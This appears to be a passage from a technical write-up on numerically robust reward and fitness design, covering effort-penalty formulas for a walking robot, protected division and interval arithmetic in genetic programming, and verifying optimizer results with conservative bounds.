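Errors in the training algorithm can have the same effects. According to *DERAIL* (2020), many implementations of imitation learning, in which a program learns from demonstrations, wrongly assign a value of zero to the state that ends an episode. In *DERAIL*'s small test for this error, the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one version and −1 in the other. A program biased towards ending episodes does well with −1 and badly with +1, so the designer should run both versions.

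### Subtracting effort instead of dividing by it

The formula r = v − kE, where k is a fixed weight, has no denominator. With k = 0.05, the reward is 0.5 for walking at 1 metre per second, 1 for gliding and 0 for standing still. Gliding therefore gives twice as much reward as walking, compared with 10,000 times as much under v / (E + 0.001).

The designer has to choose k, and the choice determines how the robot moves. If E = 10v², the best speed is 1 / (20k):

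| Weight k | Best speed | Reward for walking at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 m/s | 0.9 |
| 0.05 | 1 m/s | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 m/s | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 m/s | −4 |

With the two larger weights, a robot that starts out walking at 1 metre per second loses points at every step, so the easiest improvement for the optimizer to find may be falling over to end the episode. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* also warns that early termination can do harm when positive and negative terms are badly balanced.

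Subtraction doesn't prevent overflow. A torque large enough to make E infinite now gives a reward of minus infinity, or NaN if the speed is infinite too. A false speed of 10⁸ metres per second still gives a reward of 10⁸, so this formula also needs range checks on speed and torque.

### Protected division in genetic programming

Researchers in genetic programming have decades of experience with such repairs. Genetic programming evolves programs or formulas, and its best-known use is symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of data. It combines operators almost at random, so any operator may receive any number as input, and a division may receive a zero denominator. The common solution, which John Koza used in early work, is protected division. *Interval Arithmetic and Interval-Aware Operators for Genetic Programming* (Dick, 2017) describes it as an operator that returns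 1 whenever the denominator is zero.

In the efficiency reward, this would create a new loophole. A robot with its motors off would receive 1 per step whatever its speed, so standing still would earn ten times as much reward as walking. The gplearn library returns 1 for any denominator between −0.001 and 0.001. That limits the reward at 1 metre per second to about 1,000, which the robot can get by keeping E just above 0.001. The library's developer explains in the discussion that the threshold came from sample code in a textbook.

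In *Improving Symbolic Regression with Interval Arithmetic and Linear Scaling* (2003), Keijzer instead applied interval arithmetic to each formula, much as Astrée does to C code, and rejected the formula if a denominator's range included zero. Keijzer explains in the slides *GP for Symbolic Regression* that protection guards only a single point, not the region around it. Keijzer combined the interval check with linear scaling, which fits the best a + b · f(x) for each formula f, so the search only has to find the right shape.

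*Robust Symbolic Regression with Affine Arithmetic* (Pennachin, Looks and de Vasconcelos, 2010) repeated Keijzer's 15 test problems with 150 runs per method. It defined an error as destructive if the mean squared error on new data exceeded 100,000.

| Method | Problems with destructive errors | Highest share of runs affected |
|---|---|---|
| Protected operators | 12 of 15 | 71% |
| Intervals and linear scaling | 2 of 15 | 2% |
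| Affine forms and linear scaling | 2 of 15 | 2% |
| The same, with a limit on the output range | 0 of 15 | 0% |

Fluctuat uses the same kind of affine forms. The last method also discards formulas whose possible output lies too far outside the range of the training data, which is similar to proving an upper limit on a reward. In exchange for the extra safety, it fitted the training data worse on several problems. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of intervals, because the method with protected operators had no linear scaling. Pennachin and colleagues report that neither scaling nor range analysis was reliable without the other.

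On one problem, Keijzer found destructive errors in 98 percent of runs without intervals, but Pennachin and colleagues saw them in at most 7 percent. They suggest that Keijzer's program was better at fine-tuning constants, which may have let it place a division by zero exactly between two training points. If so, a stronger optimizer made these errors more common.

Dick tested the function x₁ to the power x₂, with 20 training points per run. Without protection or intervals, 82 of 100 runs failed to find a useful formula, and protected operators did not handle the problem properly either. Intervals gave much better results on new data, but they also excluded the nearly perfect answer exp(x₂ · log x₁), which several runs without intervals found. That formula is correct everywhere except at x₁ = 0, where the logarithm is undefined.

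Rejecting invalid formulas also slowed the search. The share of invalid formulas barely fell over the generations, because random changes kept producing new ones. Dick therefore made the program replace the faulty operator whenever a change made a formula invalid, which restored most of the lost speed. The method still gave extreme errors on three other data sets, because Dick had estimated the input ranges from the training data and the new data went beyond them. Measuring the ranges from all the data eliminated the extreme errors.

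A formula can still return infinity when only some of its operators are protected. In *Guidelines for defining benchmark problems in Genetic Programming*, Nicolau, Agapitos and colleagues (2015) protected division, logarithms and square roots, but not the exponential function. On their first three test functions, up to 4 percent of runs still produced a formula that returned infinity for at least one of 50,000 new inputs.

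*Comparison of symbolic regression algorithms in Star/galaxy/quasar separation* (2026) still uses protected division with PySR, a popular symbolic regression program. PySR's *Operators* documentation page instead suggests returning NaN for invalid inputs. According to the page, the search then favours formulas that avoid those inputs, though this preference covers only the training data.

*Symbolic Regression Diagnostics of 1D Lyman Alpha Forest Emulator* (2026) replaces division by the analytic quotient x / √(1 + y²), whose denominator is never below 1. Its formulas need well-defined derivatives, which protected division can't guarantee because its result jumps at zero. With v and E in place of x and y, gliding at 1 metre per second earns 1 and walking earns about 0.1, so the incentive is about the same as with a constant of 1. The formula also loses the denominator's sign, so a score of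 −2 and a baseline of −4 give −0.49 instead of 0.5.

### Paying only for what the code can prove

The code can also calculate the reward itself with interval arithmetic and give the robot only the lower bound, so uncertainty never raises the reward. AlphaEvolve used the same rule for its sofa score.

For example, the code can treat each stored position as uncertain by half an ulp. At a position of 10 metres, a walking robot's speed then lies between 0.9999 and 1.0001 metres per second, and its reward hardly changes. A robot that creeps forward by one ulp per step has a speed between 0 and 0.00019, so it earns nothing. Without this safeguard, it would have earned 0.095 under the reward v / (E + 0.001).

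The rule doesn't correct a bad incentive. The gliding robot's speed is also at least 0.9999, so its lower bound is still about 1,000. The rule also works poorly with plain v / E. If the robot stands still with its motors off, its speed could be slightly negative while E is zero, which makes the lower bound minus infinity. Conservative scoring works best with a formula that has no singularity, such as v − kE.

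In *A Hybrid GP Approach for Numerically Robust Symbolic Regression*, Raidl used a similar rule. The program tracks how many digits of each result are reliable and adds the largest possible rounding error to the score. Any overflow, underflow or undefined value gets the worst score. When Raidl switched off the penalty for lost digits, the search often exploited catastrophic cancellation. One formula had a mean squared error of 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵, but 0.044 once the score included the possible rounding error. Near one end of the input range, one of its terms is almost four million, while the correct result is about −1.4. This is direct evidence that an optimizer will exploit rounding if the score doesn't account for it.

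Interval calculations take longer than ordinary arithmetic. Adding two intervals takes two ordinary additions, and multiplying them can take four products and several comparisons. The extra time is acceptable for a short reward function. Raidl's method took 10 to 15 times as long per formula as ordinary genetic programming, but that includes the time spent fitting coefficients and simplifying formulas.

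Applying intervals to the whole simulation is usually impractical because the bounds can widen at every step. If an uncertainty of 10⁻⁷ metres grows by 10 percent per step, it reaches 19 metres after 200 steps. The lower bounds are then almost useless for comparing policies, and the optimizer has no gradient to follow. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve works very well when the score is smooth enough to improve gradually, but sometimes performs poorly otherwise.

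Some researchers therefore search with a fast score and verify the result afterwards. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) looks for a bound on how quickly the number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply matrices grows with their size. Each optimization run uses floating-point numbers and takes about five hours on one GPU. A separate program then converts the solution to exact fractions, replaces each logarithm with a fraction rounded in the safe direction, and recalculates the bound.

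*AutoNumerics-Zero* (2023) evolves programs that compute functions such as the exponential. It scores each candidate on a sample of inputs, and the researchers later prove error bounds for the most important programs. They divide the input range into many small intervals, which keeps the bound on each interval tight.

This approach works well when searching for a single formula or mathematical object, because the researcher can discard a false solution and continue. In reinforcement learning, a check after training can reject a policy that exploited the fast score, but the designer still has to repeat the training. The designer should therefore recalculate the best episodes' rewards with the conservative score throughout training, and stop the run if the two scores diverge.
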